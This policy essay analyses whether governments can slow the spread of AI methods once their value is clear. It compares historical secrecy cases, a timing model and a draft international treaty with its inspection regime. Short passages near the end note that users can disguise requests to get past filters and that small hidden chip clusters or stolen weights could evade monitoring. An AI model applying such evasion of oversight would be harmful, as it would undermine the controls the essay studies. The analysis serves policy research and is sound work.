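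Epoch AI doubts that followers will invent faster than the leaders. Laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, so the leaders, who have more of it, can test more ideas. They also pay more for researchers. Google and OpenAI had plenty of compute when they developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Scarce compute does encourage efficient designs, and DeepSeek has produced several.

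Copying also helps leaders, who read the papers that followers publish. Research on other industries suggests that the benefit of copying is limited, too. By one estimate, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms with similar technology increase their research spending by 10 percent. Epoch AI admits that market value is a poor proxy for model performance, but an effect of that size would hardly offset a tenfold difference in compute. Distillation more clearly helps followers, though probably by less than a factor of ten.

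The best counterexample is DeepSeek-R1, which came close to o1 with about a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. But the o1 figure is speculative, and reasoning was an unusually large advance that OpenAI had only just begun to exploit. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after o1's announcement. If so, a rival with ample compute and experienced staff needed almost no time once it knew what to build.

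Chinese models have also stayed close behind American ones, trailing by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent, citing Stanford University's AI Index.

A rough calculation shows that these facts are compatible with a lasting tenfold gap in effective compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods and data make training ten times as efficient each year. Suppose both sides adopt these improvements at the same time and quadruple their training compute every year, which is about the past rate for notable models. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 40-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute reaches the leader's present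 level after log 10 / log 40 years, or seven and a half months. The 80 percent interval for Epoch AI's efficiency estimate runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, which gives lags of about 13 months at the low end and five months at the high end.

The close match with the observed lag is partly luck. The tenfold figure compares companies' total spending, and the gap in compute between individual models may be smaller. Distillation and training for particular tests could also shorten the measured lag. But the calculation shows how the spread of ideas and the lack of compute together determine the lag. Without new methods from the leader, the follower's effective compute would grow only fourfold a year, and it would fall further behind every month. With them, the lag stays roughly constant, and its length depends on the difference in compute. A leader that increased its compute faster than its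 rivals would therefore extend its lead even if it kept no secrets. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

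## Earlier attempts to restrict knowledge after its importance was clear

Long before large language models existed, governments dealt with rivals who had an idea but lacked the means to use it. Governments and others have tried to restrict nuclear physics, encryption, virus research and an early language model after someone recognized their importance. The outcomes depended on when people recognized that importance, when the restriction began, how much was already public, and whether using the knowledge required anything scarce.

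### Nuclear fission

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons can split uranium atoms. If each split released enough neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction that might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, had worried about this for five years. He had patented a chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary from an AI safety institute, judges that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

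*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs Szilard's next attempt from letters and interviews. In February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that physicists might have to keep some results private. In March, Joliot's group published evidence that fission releases neutrons, and Szilard and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found the same independently. Szilard's circle then enlisted the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, and won support from leading British physicists. Joliot refused in April. He disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would comply, and thought, because of a mistaken news release, that Americans had already announced the main result.

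On April 22, his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Szilard had more success in 1940. In February he withheld his own paper on reactor design. That spring, a Columbia administrator asked Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good moderator (the material that slows neutrons in a reactor). In late May, Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper. Turner had not realized that it described the easiest route to a bomb, through plutonium. In June, the physicist Gregory Breit began asking journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Smyth's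 *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, calls this voluntary arrangement "very successful in preventing publication".

Seventeen months after news of fission reached America, physicists everywhere knew that uranium splits, that it releases neutrons and that the rare isotope uranium-235 is the part that matters. But not all of them knew how few neutrons carbon absorbs. German scientists measured this later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's value for carbon's absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

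The graphite case is the best evidence that withholding one fact can have a large effect even after its importance is clear, but it is not conclusive. Some historians argue that German officials knew purer graphite might work and chose heavy water because it seemed cheaper. Germany also never made an industrial effort on the American scale, so even a working reactor might not have led to a bomb.

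The halt in publication also drew attention to the research. In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission papers had vanished from Western journals, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. Soviet spies had already reported on British nuclear work, so Flerov's letter was at most one cause of the decision to start one.

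### Secret by default

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb works. The act made information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials secret by default. This rule, often called "born secret", covered private citizens' own ideas as well as government documents. The act also gave the government ownership of those materials.

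Much was already public, including Smyth's account. Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012) describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania started from that account to write a textbook on fission, which they finished in early 1946. They went beyond it where their own knowledge allowed, and the introduction maintained that any physicist in any country could have worked out the same things from published sources.

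The government invoked the act in March 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Howard Morland, the journalist who wrote it, had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. More than 26 years had passed since the first American test of such a bomb, and four other countries had tested their own. The judge doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, and he barred publication. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in its November issue.

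The lawsuit delayed one article by about seven months and brought it far more readers. It probably did not change who could build a hydrogen bomb, because the design needs a fission bomb to set it off, and a reader without plutonium or enriched uranium could not make one.

### Public-key cryptography

Older forms of encryption require two people to share a secret key before they can exchange messages. With public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps a second one private for decrypting them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea in November 1976. In 1977, three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical version, and *Scientific American* invited readers to write in for a copy of the paper describing it.

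That July, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, wrote to an engineers' association as a private citizen, warning that publishing such work or presenting it to foreigners could violate arms export rules. MIT held back the copies while lawyers looked into it. At a conference in October, Hellman presented two students' papers himself because a university lawyer worried about the students' legal risk. The letter delayed the researchers by a few months. MIT mailed the copies in December, and a journal published the paper in February 1978.

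In the early 1980s, the NSA and academics set up a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send cryptography manuscripts to the agency before publication. Researchers could ignore the agency's advice, and open research in the field kept growing.

Export controls had more effect because they applied to products. During much of the 1990s, the US government generally let companies export mass-market software only if its encryption used short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days with borrowed computer time. Programmers abroad knew how to write stronger encryption, and PGP, a strong American program, had been circulating online since 1991. Yet many foreign customers used weak encryption because it came with their software. The government relaxed most of these rules in 2000, after years of pressure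 from industry.

Complete secrecy from the start had not lasted either. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, had devised public-key cryptography first, including a method equivalent to RSA in 1973, and had told only their allies. The MIT group found the RSA method independently less than four years later.

### Bird flu that spreads through the air

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier described his team's result at a conference in September. In December, an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods and the exact mutations out of the published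 papers.

Other scientists already knew the most suggestive part, that a handful of mutations might be enough. Officials also failed to find a workable way to give the full papers only to people who needed them, such as those monitoring outbreaks. In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, the board reversed itself, voting to support publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's 12 to 6. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

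Controls on the experiments lasted longer than controls on the text. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. From 2014 to 2017, the US government withheld new funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous, and it then introduced an extra review. These measures reduced how much further work publicly funded laboratories could do, although the mutations already found remained known.

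### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. It published a paper on the design but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released a 124-million-parameter version that day, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on November 5. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that others could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the risks.

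Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size on August 22, 189 days after the announcement. They adapted public code from a similar model and collected web pages much as OpenAI had described. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and argued that anyone with that much money could do the same. Their model did about as well as OpenAI's on several standard collections of text.

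In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey, people rated the full model's writing only slightly more credible than the August version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). OpenAI had also built a detector that recognized the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, but it did not consider this accurate enough to rely on alone. It described the staged release as a useful test of how to publish powerful models.

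The delay gave researchers time to study detection and misuse. It is less clear that it prevented any harm, because the record would look the same if few people had wanted to misuse the model. The students' version had already been available for 75 days when the delay ended, which makes a lack of interest in misuse the more likely explanation.

OpenAI also withheld the weights of GPT-3. Meta's replica took far longer to appear, partly because a training run of that size was too expensive for two students to cover with free cloud credits.

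### The cryptography request of December 2026

The most recent case is still unfolding. On December 3, 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that at least three companies, including Google, had been telling the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

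DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, reported on December 8 that the NSA did not say whether it had made such a request. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported the same day that the agency was disputing accounts of a pause.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, but they did not mention a pause. The weaknesses do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

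Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described AI-discovered attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. It was probably more open because neither attack threatened systems in use.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports care over what researchers disclose but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks. Goldwasser also argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, a point supported by two companies having just made such discoveries separately. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by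 Obscurity"*, similarly argue that a software flaw is itself the vulnerability, and that hiding it does not stop an attacker from finding it.

Still, a delay can be worthwhile even if others will eventually find the same thing. Security researchers often tell the developer about a flaw privately and publish only after allowing time for a fix, which Hall and colleagues call coordinated disclosure. In this case, a fix already exists, and each month of secrecy lets more organizations install it. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills. If rivals trailed by that much in this mathematics, the companies might finish protecting their own systems just in time, but most other organizations would not.

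The public warnings also help rivals, who now know that there are weaknesses to find and that AI models can find them. Rivals got the same kind of hint from o1's release.

### What American law allows

The NSA could ask for a pause without a new law, but forcing one on unwilling researchers would be much harder. Under the First Amendment, American courts are particularly hostile to prior restraint, in which the government blocks publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

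Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect a court to treat the classification of AI research as a prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A paper on a training method would rarely meet that test, since any harm would depend on what others later did with the method and whether they had the chips. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought that an article about the hydrogen bomb met the standard, but the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled. Few other courts have considered secret research, partly because a trial can force the government to reveal more of what it wants to hide.

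Two existing laws look more useful than they are.

- The Atomic Energy Act's default secrecy covers only nuclear information. Mark and Scher regard it as a precedent for AI but think that Congress would have to pass new legislation.
- The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, even one developed with private money. In 1978, officials used it against two cryptography inventions and withdrew the orders within months after protests. The act does little about a method that researchers simply post online without seeking a patent.

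It is less clear whether the government can restrict the publication of code. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged export rules that required a license to publish an encryption program. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the Supreme Court could consider the question. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights, because engineers read and discuss only the algorithms. Restrictions on releasing weights would therefore be easier to defend than restrictions on papers.

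The First Amendment does not cover hardware, and people can also agree to secrecy. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government could enforce a secrecy agreement against a former CIA officer, and companies bind their own staff to secrecy by contract. A voluntary pause avoids most constitutional problems, unless officials back their request for one with threats.

### Why some restrictions had an effect

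| Case | Significance clear | Restriction began | Already public | What the restriction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Early 1939 | Spring 1940 | Fission, the release of neutrons, the role of uranium-235 | Withheld the carbon result and the plutonium route, possibly slowing Germany |
| Hydrogen bomb article | 1952 | March 1979 | Much of the physics, in scattered sources | Delayed one article by about seven months |
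| Public-key cryptography | 1976–1977 | July 1977 | The central idea | Delayed papers by months; export rules weakened products for years |
| H5N1 | September 2011 | December 2011 | That the altered virus was possible | Delayed two papers by months; reduced later experiments |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | The same day | The design and a small version | Kept a full-size model from the public for six months |
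| Cryptographic weaknesses | By summer 2026 | Reportedly autumn 2026 | In December, that weaknesses exist | Unknown; may gain time for repairs |

Nobody managed to withdraw an idea that was already public. The restrictions that worked withheld a particular fact that rivals still needed, as with carbon, or controlled something other than information, such as exported products, research money or uranium.

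Scarce material seems to have mattered most for nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in under three years, but they had no plutonium to build it with. Even with stolen plans, the Soviet Union had needed years, partly to produce the material. Since secrecy and control of materials operated together after 1946, it is unclear how much secrecy alone would have achieved. The other cases suggest much less, because a reader of the RSA paper needed only a computer to use its method.

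Machine learning falls between these two. Using a method like R1's at full strength takes many specialized chips, and a government can restrict chips more easily than papers. But chips differ from uranium in three ways that make restrictions less effective. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, as it did for GPT-3's, whereas a bomb still needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium. Chips also have countless ordinary uses, so restricting them creates the kind of commercial opposition that helped end the encryption rules. And once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, which is impossible with plutonium.

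Restricting machine learning ideas would also require many more people to cooperate. In 1940, a few dozen physicists and journal editors could keep fission papers out of print, and the war gave them a strong reason to do so. A year earlier, one refusal had been enough to defeat the same plan. Machine learning researchers post papers online without waiting for a journal, and many of the best work in rival countries. A secret known to only two or three companies, such as the details of the 2026 weaknesses, resembles the 1940 case more than a published method does.

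These comparisons probably understate how effective secrecy can be, because failed attempts tend to become public and successful ones may not. Outsiders learned of GCHQ's discovery only in 1997, when the British government chose to reveal it, but secrecy had protected the method itself for less than four years.

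## What a restriction imposed after recognition could still change

A restriction imposed after an idea's importance is clear can slow only developers who do not yet have the idea. How long it delays them depends on how early it starts and whether it restricts something they still need.

### A simple timing model

The following model is an illustration and does not describe any real case. Suppose that half of all capable developers acquire an idea within four months, and that every developer without it has the same constant chance of acquiring it at any moment. The share that has the idea after t months is then

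share = 1 − 2^(−t/4)

This gives 16 percent after one month, 50 percent after four and 88 percent after twelve. Now suppose a government imposes a control that halves the rate, so progress that would have taken one month takes two. If the control starts at month one, the halfway point moves from month four to month seven, because the remaining three months become six. If it starts at month three, the halfway point moves only to month five.

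| Control starts | Half have the idea | 88 percent have the idea | Share after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Month 4 | Month 12 | 88 percent |
| Month 1 | Month 7 | Month 23 | 68 percent |
| Month 3 | Month 5 | Month 21 | 73 percent |
| Month 6 | Month 4 | Month 18 | 79 percent |

In this model, a control delays each developer by as many months as that developer still needed to acquire the method when the control began. A late control therefore barely affects the fastest followers but can hold back slow ones for many months. A government worried about one strong rival would gain little from a control that started at month three. If its concern was the number of organizations that had the method a year later, even a control that started at month six would have some effect.

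Developers with the most chips and experienced staff tend to adopt an idea first, as they did after o1, so early adopters matter out of proportion to their number. Some developers also find an idea independently. If independent discovery accounts for half of the rate of adoption, a perfect ban on copying could at most halve that rate.

The model no longer applies if even one developer publishes the full method. If that happened in month five, the share of developers with the idea would jump to nearly 100 percent, however well the control had worked until then. A government also can't reverse earlier spread with a stricter rule, because it can't make developers forget what they know. Even a control that stopped all further spread at month three would leave 41 percent of developers with the idea.

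### A draft agreement to restrict chips and research

Some proposals would restrict much more than one idea. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI wants to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for decades.

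The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored facilities. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not assist banned research, including by teaching or publishing it. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

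Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They include research restrictions because better methods would otherwise make up for the limits on chips.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways for governments to check that others are obeying restrictions on AI research, ranging from rewards for whistleblowers to automated code review. Scher does not decide which research to restrict, and warns that some of the methods are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable. The list is useful here because it covers every target a late restriction could have.

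### The idea itself

Once an idea is public, a ban on teaching and publishing it can keep it from some newcomers and discourage people from using it openly. Investors and law-abiding companies would probably withdraw. Scher guesses that under the treaty, total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative, and it depends on credible enforcement.

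Officials could find open violations by reading new papers and public code, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency reviews scientific literature for signs of nuclear work, but they could not detect someone reading an old copy of a paper at home.

The number of people to watch depends on how far the idea has spread. Scher and colleagues estimate, based partly on the names listed in company papers, that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Governments could plausibly interview many of them. But Hugging Face, whose free software includes GRPO, had about 8 million users by April 2025, and interviews would be hopeless if an idea had reached even a small fraction of them.

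### Details that nobody has published

A late restriction can still protect what the originators left out of their paper, such as training settings, data and records of failed experiments. Scher suggests securing the methods and data that AI companies now hold, so that others would know only what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the leaders. Scher concedes that this would delay a forbidden project only at first and would give no lasting assurance that the project had not advanced. Many secrets are also hard to protect because they are small pieces of knowledge.

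DeepSeek did not at first publish its value for the training setting ε, a single number, and the DAPO team found its own fixes for unstable training without it. Secrecy would probably work better for large collections of practice tasks with automatic checkers, because a rival cannot memorize them or guess them from a hint.

Leaks are difficult to detect directly. Inspectors could test a rival's models for improvements that its known methods do not explain. But Scher notes that researchers cannot yet predict a model's abilities well from the resources used to build it, so a surprising score would be a reason to investigate but would not prove a leak. Scher also doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state.

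### Follow-up improvements

Controls on later improvements can achieve more, because the first published version of an idea is rarely the best. For example, the DAPO team's five fixes added 20 points to plain GRPO's AIME score. A government that had restricted such research in February 2025 would have been too late for GRPO but not for those fixes, if it could have enforced the rule in China.

Follow-up research also determines how long a limit on training compute remains useful. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. They put DeepSeek-R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times their upper limit. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, developers could train a model as good as R1 within the limit after about 15 months. After five and a half years, they could train one with less than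 10²² FLOP, below which the draft requires no approval. With Epoch AI's faster estimate of a factor of ten each year, these times fall to about seven months and just over two and a half years.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A jump of that size could undermine the limits with little warning.

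Scher considers reviewing training code at large data centers an especially valuable check for this problem. A secret group might test new methods on a few hidden chips, but it would probably want a large data center to exploit them. If governments monitored these data centers, the group would have to submit its training code for review. Inspectors, or an automated system that protects trade secrets, would confirm that every method in the code was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI.

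The check does not cover methods that a group develops and uses entirely in hidden data centers. Reviewers would also find it hard to judge what is new. For example, a developer could describe dynamic sampling, the DAPO fix that skips uninformative questions, as ordinary data filtering.

Under a late control, code that uses an idea already public when the rules began would pass the check, because the idea counts as known. Inspectors could stop such code only with a list of approved methods that left the idea out. Scher and colleagues suggest such a list for the medium-sized training runs that their treaty allows.

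### Large training runs

Even after every developer knows the idea, limits on large training runs could prevent a matched replication of a large model or the training of a bigger successor. They could not prevent small-scale replications, and they would not take existing models away. The draft treaty lets people continue to run old models, so R1's abilities would remain available.

Large training runs are much easier to detect than ideas. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 H100s can be identified by their buildings and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure whether data centers with 1,000 could be found, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments could track new chips from the factory, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors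 and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inside known data centers, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work.

A limit on training compute can still miss the source of a model's ability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that most rules for advanced AI treat the size of a training run as a sign of danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 used 10²⁶. R1 falls below both thresholds, although its performance came close to o1's. The MIRI draft's limit is low enough to cover R1, but it also counts only training compute, so a developer could stay under the limit and still gain ability by using more compute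 when the model answers.

### Systems that automate research

An AI system that can do AI research can look for new methods whenever it runs, so once one exists, a government needs to limit more than training. Scher and colleagues cite this as a reason not to wait. If developers stop before training such a system, inspectors need to check only for new training, but if they stop afterwards, inspectors must also check what existing systems are doing, which is more invasive and may be impossible to do reliably.

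Scher describes several ways to delay or contain these systems. Developers could limit computer code to 5 percent of the training data and keep models below a set score on tests of AI research skill. If a capable system already existed, they could protect its weights, use automated filters to block requests for forbidden research, or restrict chips to running approved models. These measures could still keep the system away from people outside the company that built it.

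Each has a serious weakness. Nobody can currently prove an upper limit on a model's abilities, so a low test score does not show that a system is incapable of research. Users can disguise a request to get it past a filter. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so a small hidden data center with stolen weights could continue the research.

### Whether the proposed American ban covers research

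Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department set safety rules. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

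*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the central provisions of the proposed ban. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, even for internal use. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

The prohibition therefore applies to systems, not to ideas. It would cover an experiment that produced a forbidden system, and anyone who paid for that experiment, but not a paper or lecture about a training method. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, does not mention any limit on publication or on research as such. A researcher could legally publish a new training method like GRPO, but a company that used it to build a system with a listed trait would commit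 a crime. Someone who downloaded that system's weights would presumably also break the law by possessing the system.

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw models that companies already use, because its sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors are right, the ban would begin after systems that automate research already existed, so enforcement would include finding existing copies as well as preventing new ones. In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The original bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

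The sponsors also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Export controls would limit foreign developers' access to equipment, but not to published methods.

### Four positions on late control

People who consider late restrictions futile can argue that laws take too long to pass. DeepSeek's R1 appeared 130 days after o1-preview, and few legislatures could pass a law in that time. Most developers are slower than DeepSeek, but that gives legislatures little extra time, because slower developers can download a model once one fast developer shares it.

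One reply to the argument that such restrictions are futile is that fast sharing is not guaranteed. For about two years after GPT-3, nobody released the weights of a comparable model. Downloading a model also gives users its abilities but not the means to train a better one. The futility argument is therefore convincing for an idea's first version and the best-prepared rivals, but much weaker for the larger systems developers later build with the idea.

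Scher and colleagues believe that restrictions can still work by limiting compute and follow-up research. Compute accounts for most performance differences between leading models, so a limit on large training runs restrains even a developer that knows every relevant method. This limit is easier to enforce than one on research, but it loses its value if research continues. Scher thinks neither limit would be enough alone.

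The research restrictions can help without being perfect. If they slowed efficiency gains from tenfold to threefold a year, the time before a model as good as R1 fell within the treaty's limit would roughly double, from seven months to 15. The extra eight months would be worthwhile for a government that needed time to prepare, but not enough for a halt lasting decades.

Others conclude that control must come before publication. OpenAI's experience with o1 supports them, since the company gained more time by keeping its early results private than it did after rivals could see what the model could do. A review before publication could also catch a dangerous method before everyone had it.

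The main problem is knowing what to hold back. One doctoral student whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought nobody can tell in advance whether an idea will transform the field. GRPO's first paper reported only a modest gain, and most of the training methods Pan tracked never reached shared software. Scher would reduce the burden by requiring only organizations and researchers likely to do restricted work to submit to prior review, and by using automated classifiers to speed it up. Under this proposal, DeepSeek would have had to submit the GRPO paper, but reviewers would probably have approved it.

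Prior control looks more practical later, when a developer gets a striking result from a large private run. The developer then knows more about the idea's value than any outside reviewer of the original paper could have, as OpenAI did before it released o1-preview. But a government would have to either rely on the company to report the result or place its own staff there, and American law makes it difficult to silence an unwilling researcher.

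Another objection is that restricting ideas does more harm than good. Part of this argument comes from Caputo, who wrote in early 2025 that rules based on large training runs were attractive because they affected a few rich companies and left ordinary users alone. If new abilities increasingly come from other methods, regulators will have to watch more developers and more kinds of work, so their rules are more likely to be either ineffective or overbearing. Reports at the time suggested that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, but the argument requires only that other methods also matter.

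Caputo recommends more transparency, better-equipped regulators, and monitoring of data, methods and the compute that models use while answering. Five of the 25 researchers in Field and colleagues' study also clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked about it. One interviewee worried that limits would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late.

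Even supporters of restrictions acknowledge serious drawbacks. Scher warns that governments could misuse the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues also list the loss of beneficial AI, damage to industry and financial markets, and the risk that inspections reveal sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. They consider transparency insufficient because it shows governments what developers are doing without slowing the work.

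Much of this disagreement is therefore about how dangerous a method is. The benefits of open research seem to outweigh those of delaying rivals by a few months for a method like GRPO, which made models better at mathematics and code. The same delay could be very valuable if a method might lead directly to uncontrollable systems.

### Experiments too small to find

Half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. The draft treaty allows anyone to own up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips could perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days under good conditions. At that speed, all the experiments in the original transformer paper would take about 40 minutes.

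The same chips would need about eleven weeks to perform the 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP that DeepMind's scaling law implies for training a model as good as GPT-3. That run would be illegal without approval, but inspectors who watched only declared data centers would not see it. The chips would need two years to reach the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Small experiments therefore make it harder to prevent the discovery of new ideas, whether restrictions start before or after publication. Reviewing papers would keep a secret researcher's results out of journals, but the researcher could continue the work. Whistleblowers and informants might reveal an organized project, but they are unlikely to reveal one person with a few chips. Detecting that person's work by technical means would require monitoring much smaller computers, which strengthens the argument that restrictions on ideas are too burdensome.

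Controls on large runs are less vulnerable to this problem. Because small tests are a poor guide to how a method performs at scale, someone working in secret could find a promising method without being able to learn how valuable it was or use it fully. But this protection lasts only as long as powerful models need many chips, and Scher and colleagues worry that a completely different approach to AI might not need them.

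### States that stay outside

A country that does not join a restriction can continue the research and publish the results. In the timing model, a control that halves the rate from month one moves the halfway point to month seven if it covers every developer, but only to just after month five if it covers half of them. That second estimate assumes that no outsider publishes the method, since publication would give it to everyone at once.

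Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These are the times needed to reach the current frontier, not superintelligence. The estimates suggest that a few countries can gain useful time by pausing together if they include the leaders, but that a single country gains little by pausing alone.

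The draft treaty puts pressure on countries to join. Members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders without approval, which they would normally refuse. Outsiders could still rent computing power in monitored data centers, though members could stop that too. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the treaty would authorize members to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attacks on its data centers. This threat might deter a project, but it could also start a war, especially if the evidence was uncertain.

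Members could also cheat. A member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But the executive council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries run independent verification efforts and by protecting whistleblowers, including with offers of asylum.

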